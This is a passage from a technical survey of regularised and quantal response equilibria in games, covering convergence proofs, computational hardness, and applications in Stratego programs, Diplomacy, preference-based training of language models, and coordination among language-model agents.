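The constant that multiplies τ after each stage has to be close enough to one that the next stage starts near its new equilibrium. For the running game repeated with a discount factor of 0.9, τ can fall by only about 0.009% per stage under the paper's formula, so a tenfold reduction takes 27,000 stages.

Their proofs also assume that the QRE gives every action at least some fixed positive probability, which is the same at all temperatures. A game violates this assumption if its only Nash equilibrium gives some action zero probability. The algorithm still converged in a small test game of this kind, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that the assumption is an artefact of the proof.

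Cen and colleagues call schedules that halve the temperature at intervals a straightforward extension. A 2023 proof claimed that such a schedule gives a faster rate of about 1/T, but Cai and colleagues point out that the proof establishes this rate only at some rounds. After each cut in temperature, the players start moving towards a new regularised equilibrium, and the proof does not bound their exploitability while they approach it.

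In games with several states, the target also moves because the players' estimates of future payoffs keep changing. Zhang's proof compares play with an imaginary strategy that takes one exact gradient step in a state each time play visits that state. The step size limits how fast this target can move, so Zhang does not have to bound how far the exact equilibria shift.

In experiments on Leduc poker, Perolat and colleagues reduced τ exponentially from 1 to various final values. The best final value, 0.05, gave an exploitability of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for an earlier method that learns from averages. With very low final values, learning could diverge.

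### Moving the reference policy

Perolat and colleagues' other method keeps τ fixed. In the first round, the players find the equilibrium with a Kullback-Leibler penalty for deviating from the uniform strategy. They then make that equilibrium the reference policy, solve the game again, and repeat. The program DeepNash later used this method to play the board game Stratego.

To see why it works, let ρ be the current reference, x the regularised equilibrium it produces, and x* a Nash equilibrium. The choice map with a reference policy implies that, for each player,

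v(a) = τ log(x(a)/ρ(a)) + a constant,

where v(a) is the payoff of action a against the others' strategies in x. Multiply both sides by x*(a) − x(a) and add up over the actions. The constant drops out, and the logarithms combine into three divergences:

Σ (x*(a) − x(a))v(a) = τ[KL(x*‖ρ) − KL(x*‖x) − KL(x‖ρ)].

The left-hand side is what the player would gain in the original game by switching from x to x* while the others stay at x. In a two-player zero-sum game, these gains add up to the row player's payoff when only the row player uses x*, minus that payoff when only the column player does. The first payoff is at least the value of the game and the second is at most the value, so the sum is never negative. Therefore, adding up the divergences over the players,

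KL(x*‖x) ≤ KL(x*‖ρ) − KL(x‖ρ).

Each round brings the players closer to the Nash equilibrium by at least the divergence between the new strategies, x, and the old ones, ρ. The same bound holds in every monotone game. If x equals ρ, the penalty has no effect at x, so all of a player's actions earn the same payoff and the players have reached a Nash equilibrium.

The total progress over all rounds cannot exceed the initial divergence, so the moves must shrink to zero. If x* is interior, the bound on KL(x*‖x) keeps every action's probability above a positive constant. The strategies therefore have an interior limit point, and by continuity the players would not move from it, so it is a Nash equilibrium. Since the divergence from that equilibrium never rises, the whole sequence converges to it.

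Perolat and colleagues proved convergence for games in which every Nash equilibrium is interior and conjectured that it holds for all other games. Yu and colleagues require only that the regulariser be differentiable at one equilibrium. With entropy, that equilibrium must be interior, but with the squared Euclidean norm it can be any equilibrium.

### Two rounds in the running game

With log-odds r and s for the two players and τ = 1, each round solves

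r_new = r + 6q_new − 2 and s_new = s + 2 − 6p_new.

Both players start with fair coins, so r = s = 0 and the first round gives the ordinary QRE, p = 0.466 and q = 0.311. The log-odds of these probabilities, −0.136 and −0.797, become the new r and s. The second round gives p = 0.369 and q = 0.267. We can check p by adding 6q − 2 = −0.400 to r, which gives −0.536, and σ(−0.536) = 0.369. Similarly, adding 2 − 6p = −0.215 to s gives −1.012, and σ(−1.012) = 0.267, which matches q.

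| Round | p | q | Divergence from Nash | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.1133 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.0375 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.369 | 0.267 | 0.0136 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.291 | 0.0051 | 0.166 |
| 4 | 0.305 | 0.327 | 0.0019 | 0.124 |

In the second round, q moves away from 1/3, but p moves towards it by more, and the total divergence falls by 0.0239. This fall equals the divergence between the strategies of rounds 2 and 1, because the inequality holds with equality when the Nash equilibrium is interior.

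This is a version of the proximal-point method from optimisation. To minimise a difficult function, that method repeatedly minimises the function plus a penalty for moving away from the current point. The penalty makes each problem easier to solve and disappears once the point stops moving, so it does not distort the answer. In games, the method looks for an equilibrium instead of a minimum. Each round is also a single step of multiplicative weights with step size 1/τ, except that the players respond to each other's new strategies instead of their old ones. They cannot take this step directly because the new strategies depend on each other, but solving the regularised game gives the same result.

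The temperature still affects the speed but no longer the final answer. Near the Nash equilibrium of the running game, each round multiplies the distance to that equilibrium by 1/√(1 + 1.78/τ²). A higher temperature makes each round quicker to solve but requires more rounds. The table estimates the work needed to reduce the distance tenfold if the players run magnetic mirror descent in each round until that round's divergence has fallen a thousandfold.

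| τ | Distance left after a round | Rounds | Steps per round | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 1 | 6,220 | 6,220 |
| 1 | 60% | 5 | 66 | 330 |
| 10 | 99% | 262 | 3 | 786 |

### Moving on before a round has converged

The convergence proof assumes that the players solve every round exactly, which no step-by-step algorithm does. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) describes the method as provably reaching a Nash equilibrium, but Yu and colleagues point out that the proof does not apply to versions that use neural networks. They claim no guarantee for their own practical algorithm either.

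In practice, programs update the reference on a schedule. Perolat and colleagues updated it every 75,000 steps in Leduc poker, blending the old penalty into the new one over the first half of each period. Learning then converged even at very high temperatures. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) copies the current strategy into the reference every N steps, and warns that gradually lowering the penalty instead would make convergence very slow. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025) studies players who learn from sampled play, and updates the reference at each information set after a fixed number of visits. This reduced exploitability in Kuhn poker, but the evidence is experimental.

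Some proofs for gradient ascent with a squared-distance penalty allow for unfinished rounds. In *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024), the penalty pulls the players towards a weighted average of the latest reference and the first one. After the reference has moved k − 1 times, the latest has weight k/(k + 1). With exact payoffs, the players need only a number of steps proportional to log T between moves of the reference, and the error after T steps is of order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. In the running game with a penalty weight of 1 and the largest permitted step, the reference would move about eight times in 10,000 steps.

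With noisy payoffs, Abe and colleagues move the reference strategy about every T^(6/7) steps and prove an error bound of order T^(−1/7) after T steps. Halving this bound takes about 128 times as many steps, compared with about 1,000 times under the previous best rate for this kind of method.

*GARIP* (2026) updates the reference at every step to a running average of past strategies. Its interior fixed points are exact Nash equilibria, and it provably converges from nearby starting points. Convergence from any interior starting point is only conjectured, and only when the pull towards the reference is weak, because with a strong pull the method can fail to converge in larger games.

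### Following the logit path

Outside monotone games, the inequality behind the moving reference can fail, and a game may have several QREs at one temperature. Economists instead follow a curve of QREs. At λ = 1/τ = 0, the only QRE is uniform play. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost every game a single continuous curve of QREs, called the principal branch, leads from uniform play to exactly one Nash equilibrium as λ goes to infinity.

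In the coordination game where matching on heads pays 1.2 and matching on tails pays 1, the principal branch leads to heads. If both matches pay 1, the curve splits at τ = 1/2, so that version of the game is one of the exceptions. The selected equilibrium may not be the best one for the players. For example, paying each player a bonus whenever the other shows tails can make tails the better outcome without changing the branch.

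Gambit, a free software package for game theory, follows the branch with a method that Turocy published in 2005. The method alternates between a predictor step, which moves along the tangent to the curve, and a corrector step, which uses Newton's method to return to the curve. In the running game, the curve satisfies r = λ(6q − 2) and s = λ(2 − 6p). At λ = 0, the slopes of r and s with respect to λ are 1 and −1, so a predictor step to λ = 0.1 gives log-odds of r = 0.1 and s = −0.1, or p = 0.525 and q = 0.475. The corrector step then gives the exact QRE at that λ, p = 0.521 and q = 0.472.

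The program measures progress by distance along the curve instead of by λ, because the curve can turn back, making λ fall temporarily. A learner who only kept lowering the temperature could not follow the curve past such a turn and would jump to another equilibrium.

Analysts who fit QRE to data also use the principal branch to choose among several equilibria. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) selects the point on the branch with the lowest divergence from the observed play. It follows the branch beyond λ = 20 and includes the limiting Nash equilibrium as a candidate only if numerical checks confirm that the branch converges to it.

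In games played over several moves, a program can follow the agent QREs to a sequential equilibrium in the same way. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) points out that this can be numerically difficult because the logarithms of some probabilities can go to minus infinity along the path, making it unbounded. The paper therefore develops a different path with an entropy barrier.

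### Why no method is fast in every game

Path-following can take a very long time, and finding a fast algorithm for low-temperature QREs in every game is at least as hard as finding one for approximate Nash equilibria. This is because no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies at a QRE with τ = ε/log n, so the QRE is itself an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium.

Computer scientists have strong evidence that this is impossible. The evidence concerns PPAD, a class of problems that are no harder than End-of-the-Line. That problem involves an enormous network of one-way paths, described by a short program, in which each point has at most one way in and one way out. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist, and following the path will reach one, but the path may be exponentially long.

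A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would solve every problem in PPAD quickly, which most researchers believe is impossible. As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that computing approximate equilibria is PPAD-hard in four-player games, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two players. Their proofs build games in which every equilibrium simulates the program that describes the paths. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) gives the modern result that, for two players with n actions each, finding an n^(−c)-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any c > 0. Computing a QRE at τ = n^(−c)/log n is therefore PPAD-hard too.

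At high temperatures, by contrast, repeating the softmax response finds the QRE quickly. In a network where each player has three neighbours, and no neighbour can change a payoff by more than 1, a temperature above 3/2 is enough, however many players there are.

In such networks, computing a QRE can become hard at a fixed temperature. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that, for some constant ε, finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in games with many players who each interact with only a few others. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), this remains true with three neighbours and two actions per player. With two actions, the bound τ log n is about 0.69τ, so a QRE at a low enough constant temperature is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. Computing QREs is therefore PPAD-hard at some constant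 temperature, even though it is easy at a higher one.

Approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games are easier to compute if a large error is acceptable. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds strategies where neither player can gain more than about 0.31 by changing strategy, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With more players, even an error this large may not be achievable in polynomial time, because *Hardness Amplification* extends the hardness results to every fixed error below 1 for games with a constant number of players.

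Finding the kind of equilibrium the logit path leads to may be harder still. In a typical two-player game, each equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. In the coordination game, the two pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1. A path that starts from a unique solution, as the principal branch does, normally ends at an equilibrium with index +1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) shows that finding even one exact equilibrium with this index is at least as hard as every problem in PPADS, a class that contains PPAD.

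## What has regularisation contributed in large games and language models?

These hardness results do not cover two-player zero-sum games, where a program can compute a Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. But some trees are far too large for this to be practical. In Stratego, a board game where each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces, the tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes. Each player can arrange the pieces in about 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. Programs for such games store their strategy in a neural network and learn by playing against themselves (self-play). Regularisation has become a common way to keep this learning stable, and in some applications the regularised equilibrium is itself the goal.

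### DeepNash

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego without human examples or search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with a neural version of the moving-reference method. In each round, a player who takes action a loses τ log(x(a)/ρ(a)) to the opponent, where x is the player's current strategy and ρ is the reference policy. DeepNash learns from self-play with these rewards, using approximate replicator dynamics. Its new strategy then becomes the reference policy.

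A win was worth 1 and a loss −1, and τ stayed at 0.2. Making a move twice as often as the reference policy therefore reduced the reward by 0.14 each time. Training updated the reference policy every 10,000 learning steps at first and every 100,000 later, or about 160 times over 7.21 million steps.

Softmax gives even terrible moves some probability, which matters in Stratego because a game can last hundreds of moves. A blunder with a one in a thousand chance per move has a 39% chance of happening at least once in 500 moves, and an opponent could shuffle pieces and wait for it. Late in training, Perolat and colleagues therefore removed moves with a probability below 0.03 and rounded the remaining probabilities to multiples of 1/32.

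DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place in its all-time ranking. The developers of a later program, Ataraxos, argue that this result should be discounted because most strong players had already left Gravon, and because DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy and so had no reason to look for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

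### Ataraxos

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the first superhuman result in Stratego. The program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program, according to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.

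Ataraxos uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. The first has an entropy bonus, and the second has a Kullback-Leibler penalty towards a magnet that picks a movable piece at random, then one of its legal moves at random. This magnet avoids the problem of duplicate actions. Suppose a player can move a Scout, which travels any distance in a straight line, to nine squares, and can move nine other pieces to one square each. A uniform magnet over moves would pick the Scout half the time, whereas this one picks it one time in ten.

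Both temperatures fall during training, with τ equal to 0.1/k^0.3 for the arrangement and 0.05/k^0.3 for the moves in iteration k. Over about 42,000 iterations, the temperature for the moves fell from 0.05 to about 0.002. Both decline more slowly than 1/√k, the fastest decline that kept the damping going in the running game when players responded to each other's previous strategies.

The updates also get smaller. The move network's learning rate stays at its maximum for about 2,300 iterations, then drops to a twentieth of its maximum by about iteration 35,000. Sokota and colleagues found that lowering the temperature too slowly left the program weak. Lowering it too fast gave quick gains, but then the entropy collapsed, and the network could learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

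During a game, Ataraxos also searches before each move. A third network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out 1,000 short continuations to estimate the value of each legal move. It then applies one step of magnetic mirror descent to these estimates, with τ = 0.002 and η = 50. If two moves are equally likely under both the magnet and the move network, but one has an estimated value 0.01 higher, the step makes that move about 1.6 times as likely as the other. If the difference is 0.1, the step makes it 94 times as likely.

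Training Ataraxos took one week on 16 processors, plus four days on four processors for the network that guesses hidden pieces. The total cost was under $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million in 2025 prices. Ataraxos needed 163 million games, compared with about 5.5 billion for DeepNash. A fast simulator explains part of the lower cost, but not the smaller number of games.

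### Testing the regulariser separately

The match against Niemeijer tested the whole program. Sokota and colleagues also removed the parts of the search one at a time and measured the effect on playing strength in Elo points.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search without the penalty towards the magnet | 2174 |
| Search without the penalty towards the move network | 1733 |
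| Search that assumes the opponent has played at random | 2148 |

Removing the penalty towards the magnet lowers the rating by 44 points, and the 95% intervals overlap. The rating falls by 485 points without the penalty towards the move network, equivalent to scoring about 6% against the full version, because the search then relies too heavily on value estimates that hold only against the network's own style of play. So the penalty towards the move network, which limits the size of the step, matters more at this stage. This penalty would not change the equilibrium of a game.

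The training experiments do not establish what regularisation contributed. Holding the temperature constant made a material difference over three runs, but this tests the temperature schedule, not the regulariser itself.

Without search, the network won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players of Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side. It beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21 with 3 draws without search, and by 31 to 14 with 5 draws with search.

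In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared methods designed for hidden information with generic policy-gradient methods. They carried out over 7,000 training runs and wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five large games. The specialised methods were based on fictitious play, counterfactual regret minimisation or a growing population of best responses. Policy-gradient methods adjust a network's parameters to make successful actions more likely. A common one, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), clips each update so that the strategy cannot change much at once. The specialised methods did not outperform the generic ones.

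Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) add in *EMAgnet* that PPO achieved this with a strong entropy bonus. The result suggests that a program can learn such games without averaging strategies or storing old ones. Because it ranks complete algorithms, it does not measure how much of PPO's performance came from the bonus.

### Removing one penalty at a time

In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) presented KLENT, an algorithm that combines an entropy bonus of weight τ with a penalty of weight 1/η for moving away from the current strategy. This is magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet. They removed each of these two terms during training and tested the algorithm on five board games without hidden information: Animal Shogi, Gardner Chess, 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello.

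Without the entropy bonus, KLENT performed much worse in all five games. In Animal Shogi, its win rate against a fixed opponent rose to 75% and then declined, while the entropy of its strategy fell almost to zero. Without the penalty for moving away from the current strategy, the strategy changed more abruptly and performance also fell, by a large margin in 9×9 Go.

Ota and colleagues attribute the benefit of entropy in these games to continued exploration, which keeps the program from fitting its strategy too closely to its own play. Damping cycles around a mixed equilibrium cannot be the whole explanation, because players in these games have no hidden information and never need to randomise at equilibrium.

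With both penalties, KLENT reached an average win rate of 50% after 75 million simulated moves, while the best search-based competitor needed 300 million. Replacing KLENT's method of estimating values also made it worse, especially in 9×9 Go and Hex, so some of this advantage comes from better value estimation.

Ota and colleagues also proved that, in one-shot two-player zero-sum games, the update converges from nearby strategies if

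τ(τ + 2/η) > ‖R‖²/4,

where ‖R‖ is the spectral norm of the payoff matrix. In ordinary matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, the right-hand side is 1. With η = 1, the players converged at τ = 0.5, where the left-hand side is 1.25, and cycled at τ = 0.3, where it is 0.69. In the running game at τ = 1, the condition allows η up to about 1.04, which lies between the 1/9 guaranteed from any starting point and the true local limit of about 2.2.

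A second theorem covers games of limited length in which players take turns. Ota and colleagues tested it on a counting game with seven positions and two choices in each. After 2,000 games, the learned strategy matched the regularised equilibrium. After 100 games, it was already closer to the equilibrium at positions near the end than at those near the start, which fits a proof that works backwards from the final positions.

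### A fixed or a moving magnet

Maidment and colleagues kept PPO and changed the magnet. One version had an entropy bonus that fell during training, either linearly or by a power law like the one in Ataraxos. The other, EMAgnet, pulled the strategy towards that of a second network, whose parameters were a running average of the trained network's. The weight on this pull stayed constant. EMAgnet could also have a small entropy bonus.

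The experiments used three small games, each in three forms. The first was the standard game. The second added a "forfeit" action that was worse than any other outcome. In the third, players had to walk across a grid to the square for their chosen action, and forfeited if they didn't reach it. They had just enough steps to get there, so one wrong step meant a forfeit and almost every strategy was strictly dominated.

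The table gives the exploitability at the end of training, averaged over 24 runs. Maidment and colleagues average the two players' gains instead of adding them.

| Game | Entropy bonus, linear | Entropy bonus, power law | EMAgnet, current network | EMAgnet, averaged network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
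| with grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Four-card Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| with forfeit | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| with grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| with forfeit | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| with grid | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

In eight of the nine games, at least one of the two EMAgnet strategies is significantly better than both versions with a falling entropy bonus. The exception is ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the differences are not statistically significant. Each method had the same tuning budget, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

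The grid version of rock-paper-scissors shows how a uniform magnet can fail. While the entropy bonus was strong, it pushed the players to wander off and forfeit. Once it was weak enough for them to reach their squares, it was too weak to make them mix between rock, paper and scissors, and they settled near a pure strategy. A moving magnet stops pulling towards forfeits once the players have learned to avoid them, but still discourages sudden changes.

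The averaged network plays well even though averaging parameters does not average strategies. In the earlier example with a single log-odds parameter, averaging the parameter gives the normalised geometric mean of the strategies. The original version of magnetic mirror descent with a moving magnet also uses this mean. In a deep network, averaging the parameters only approximates it.

Experiments with NashDreamer also compare a moving reference with a fixed magnet. Holeček and Lisý ran DeepNash's learning method and magnetic mirror descent with and without a learned model of the game, which supplies extra simulated practice. In two games too large for exact calculation, they estimated exploitability by training ten opponents against each player's finished strategy and taking the best opponent's result. The figures below are therefore lower bounds on exploitability.

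| Game | Learned model | Fixed magnet | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | No | 0.732 | 0.356 |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | Yes | 0.763 | 0.168 |
| Battleship, 5×5 | No | 1.022 | 1.155 |
| Battleship, 5×5 | Yes | 0.817 | 1.169 |

The moving reference is clearly better in Goofspiel and somewhat worse in Battleship, though the Battleship intervals overlap. The learned model halves exploitability in one case and makes little difference in others. In Leduc poker, the model's standard settings make learning worse because it cannot represent the random deal correctly.

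Holeček and Lisý also played the Goofspiel programs against each other. The learned model had lowered exploitability but made no visible difference to win rates. The evidence from Stratego is almost entirely win rates, so it does not show how exploitable DeepNash and Ataraxos are.

### Staying close to human play

In Stratego, the designers want a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium and use the regulariser only to find one. In Diplomacy, they may want to keep the regulariser, because the full game has seven players who have to cooperate as well as compete, and a program that learns only from itself can develop conventions that human partners do not share.

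*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) uses a network trained to imitate people as the reference policy. On each turn, the program considers up to 30 likely actions for each player, then runs multiplicative weights with a Kullback-Leibler penalty towards the imitation network. The tests measured how well the program predicted human moves in 226 recorded games and scored in 700 games against the imitation network. At τ = 0.1, it predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network and scored much higher. At τ = 0.001, it was stronger and more human-like than search without a penalty.

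*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to self-play. Its program, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which players could not send messages. Two versions had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating.

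A small coordination game shows why a human reference helps. Suppose two players each earn 1 if their coins match, and people usually show heads 90% of the time. With a penalty for departing from this habit, the only equilibrium at τ = 0.2 has both players almost always showing heads, and an equilibrium near tails appears only when τ falls below about 0.18. With an entropy bonus instead, the game has equilibria near both heads and tails at τ = 0.2, and a program trained by self-play could end up at either.

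Bakhtin and colleagues prove that their planning algorithm has low regret in the game with modified payoffs. With seven players, this implies only that the record of joint play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria of the modified game, not that play converges to a regularised equilibrium.

### Preferences between answers

Developers often train language models on human judgements of which of two answers is better. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a score to each answer and trains the model to produce answers with high scores. But if people's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can agree with all of them.

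Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, treats the comparison as a game. Two players each submit an answer, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer theirs. The payoffs always add up to 1, so this is a zero-sum game apart from a constant. The reference policy ρ is the model before this training, and the penalty for leaving it keeps the new model from drifting too far. At the regularised equilibrium,

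x(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(P(y)/τ),

where P(y) is the probability that people prefer answer y to one drawn from x. Because the game is monotone, there is exactly one such equilibrium at each temperature.

Suppose that in the circular example people choose the preferred answer 90% of the time, and the starting model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium probabilities are 0.46, 0.21 and 0.33. The probability of C more than triples because people usually prefer C to A, the starting model's most likely answer. Without the penalty, the model would give each answer a third of the time, regardless of its starting probabilities.

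The algorithms resemble those for ordinary games. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses a look-ahead update, which effectively takes two iterations per change of strategy, and proves that the last iterate converges exponentially to the regularised equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses two reference policies. The first is the starting model, which limits drift and determines the equilibrium. The second is the strategy from the previous round, which stabilises learning without changing the equilibrium. Without the second reference, the proof of convergence needs a stability condition on the regularisation, and learning may be unstable if that condition fails.

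In practice, developers have to learn the payoffs from people's comparisons of answers, and a model that keeps producing similar answers yields little information about different ones. According to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), most earlier analyses assume that the preference game is fixed and known. The paper's method therefore explores deliberately and uses a regulariser based on supervised fine-tuning to keep learning stable.

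### Coordinating several language models

A team of language models can fail because its members follow different working methods, as when one divides a problem into parts while another acts as if in a debate. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats each working method as an equilibrium and uses entropy regularisation so that only one remains. Its heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium is a logit QRE in which the temperature can differ between agents and situations.

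Xie and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a coupling constant L_c, which measures how strongly changes in the agents' strategies reinforce each other. In the one-shot coordination game where matching pays 1, L_c is 1/2, so the condition gives the exact threshold for uniqueness. L_c is zero in zero-sum games. They describe a game with L_c = 0 as fully cooperative, but the coordination game is fully cooperative and has a positive L_c.

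The same paper also gives a simpler condition, based on contraction, that can require a high temperature. For three agents with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, its general bound requires a temperature above 165. At that temperature, no action could be more than 1.13 times as likely as another, however much better it was. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that even the sharper condition can be too conservative for language models, and they use it mainly to guide the design.

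A unique equilibrium may also be a poor one, such as random play in the coordination game. An entropy bonus cannot favour one of two equally good conventions, but a reference policy can if it already leans towards one, as a policy based on human play does in Diplomacy.

Xie and colleagues tested two versions of their method on eleven benchmarks. One leaves the language models unchanged and learns which prompt settings to give them, and the other fine-tunes the models. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the two versions improved on comparable methods by averages of 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points. These gains are for complete systems, so they do not show how much comes from selecting a single equilibrium.

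### Which proofs survive a neural network?

Most convergence proofs assume that a player can change the probabilities at one decision without affecting those at any other. This holds when the probabilities are stored in a table, but a network uses the same parameters for every decision, so an update that improves play in one position can make it worse in another. Sokota and colleagues give this as one reason why Ataraxos can take larger steps in search than in training, since a search step changes only the current decision.

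| Work | What the proof covers | What differs in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Convergence to Nash equilibrium when the players solve each round exactly | A network, sampled games and unfinished rounds |
| Ota and colleagues | Local convergence in one-shot games, and convergence in finite turn-taking games | Networks estimate both strategies and values |
| Holeček and Lisý | Convergence to Nash equilibrium with a perfect, fixed model of the game and exact learning dynamics | The program learns the model and the strategy together |
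| *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* | Exponential convergence with a separate parameter for each answer | A language model shares its parameters among all answers |
| *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* | Convergence with high probability for a general class of parameterised strategies | The proof allows for shared parameters and inexact rounds |
| Xie and colleagues | Exponential convergence when temperatures exceed the coupling constant and the payoffs are smooth enough | Clipping, sampling and limited networks add errors |

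The assumption of a separate parameter for each answer is unrealistic, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 pieces. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* comes closest to covering real language models, because its result applies to parameterised strategies in general.

Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as converging to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but this cannot be checked directly. Measuring DeepNash's exploitability would require computing a best response, which they consider intractable in Stratego.

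The same training methods also work in games that the zero-sum theorems do not cover. Sokota and colleagues applied them to Hanabi, a card game in which all players cooperate, and to dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. They achieved the best results to date in both, although there is no proof that learning should converge in either.
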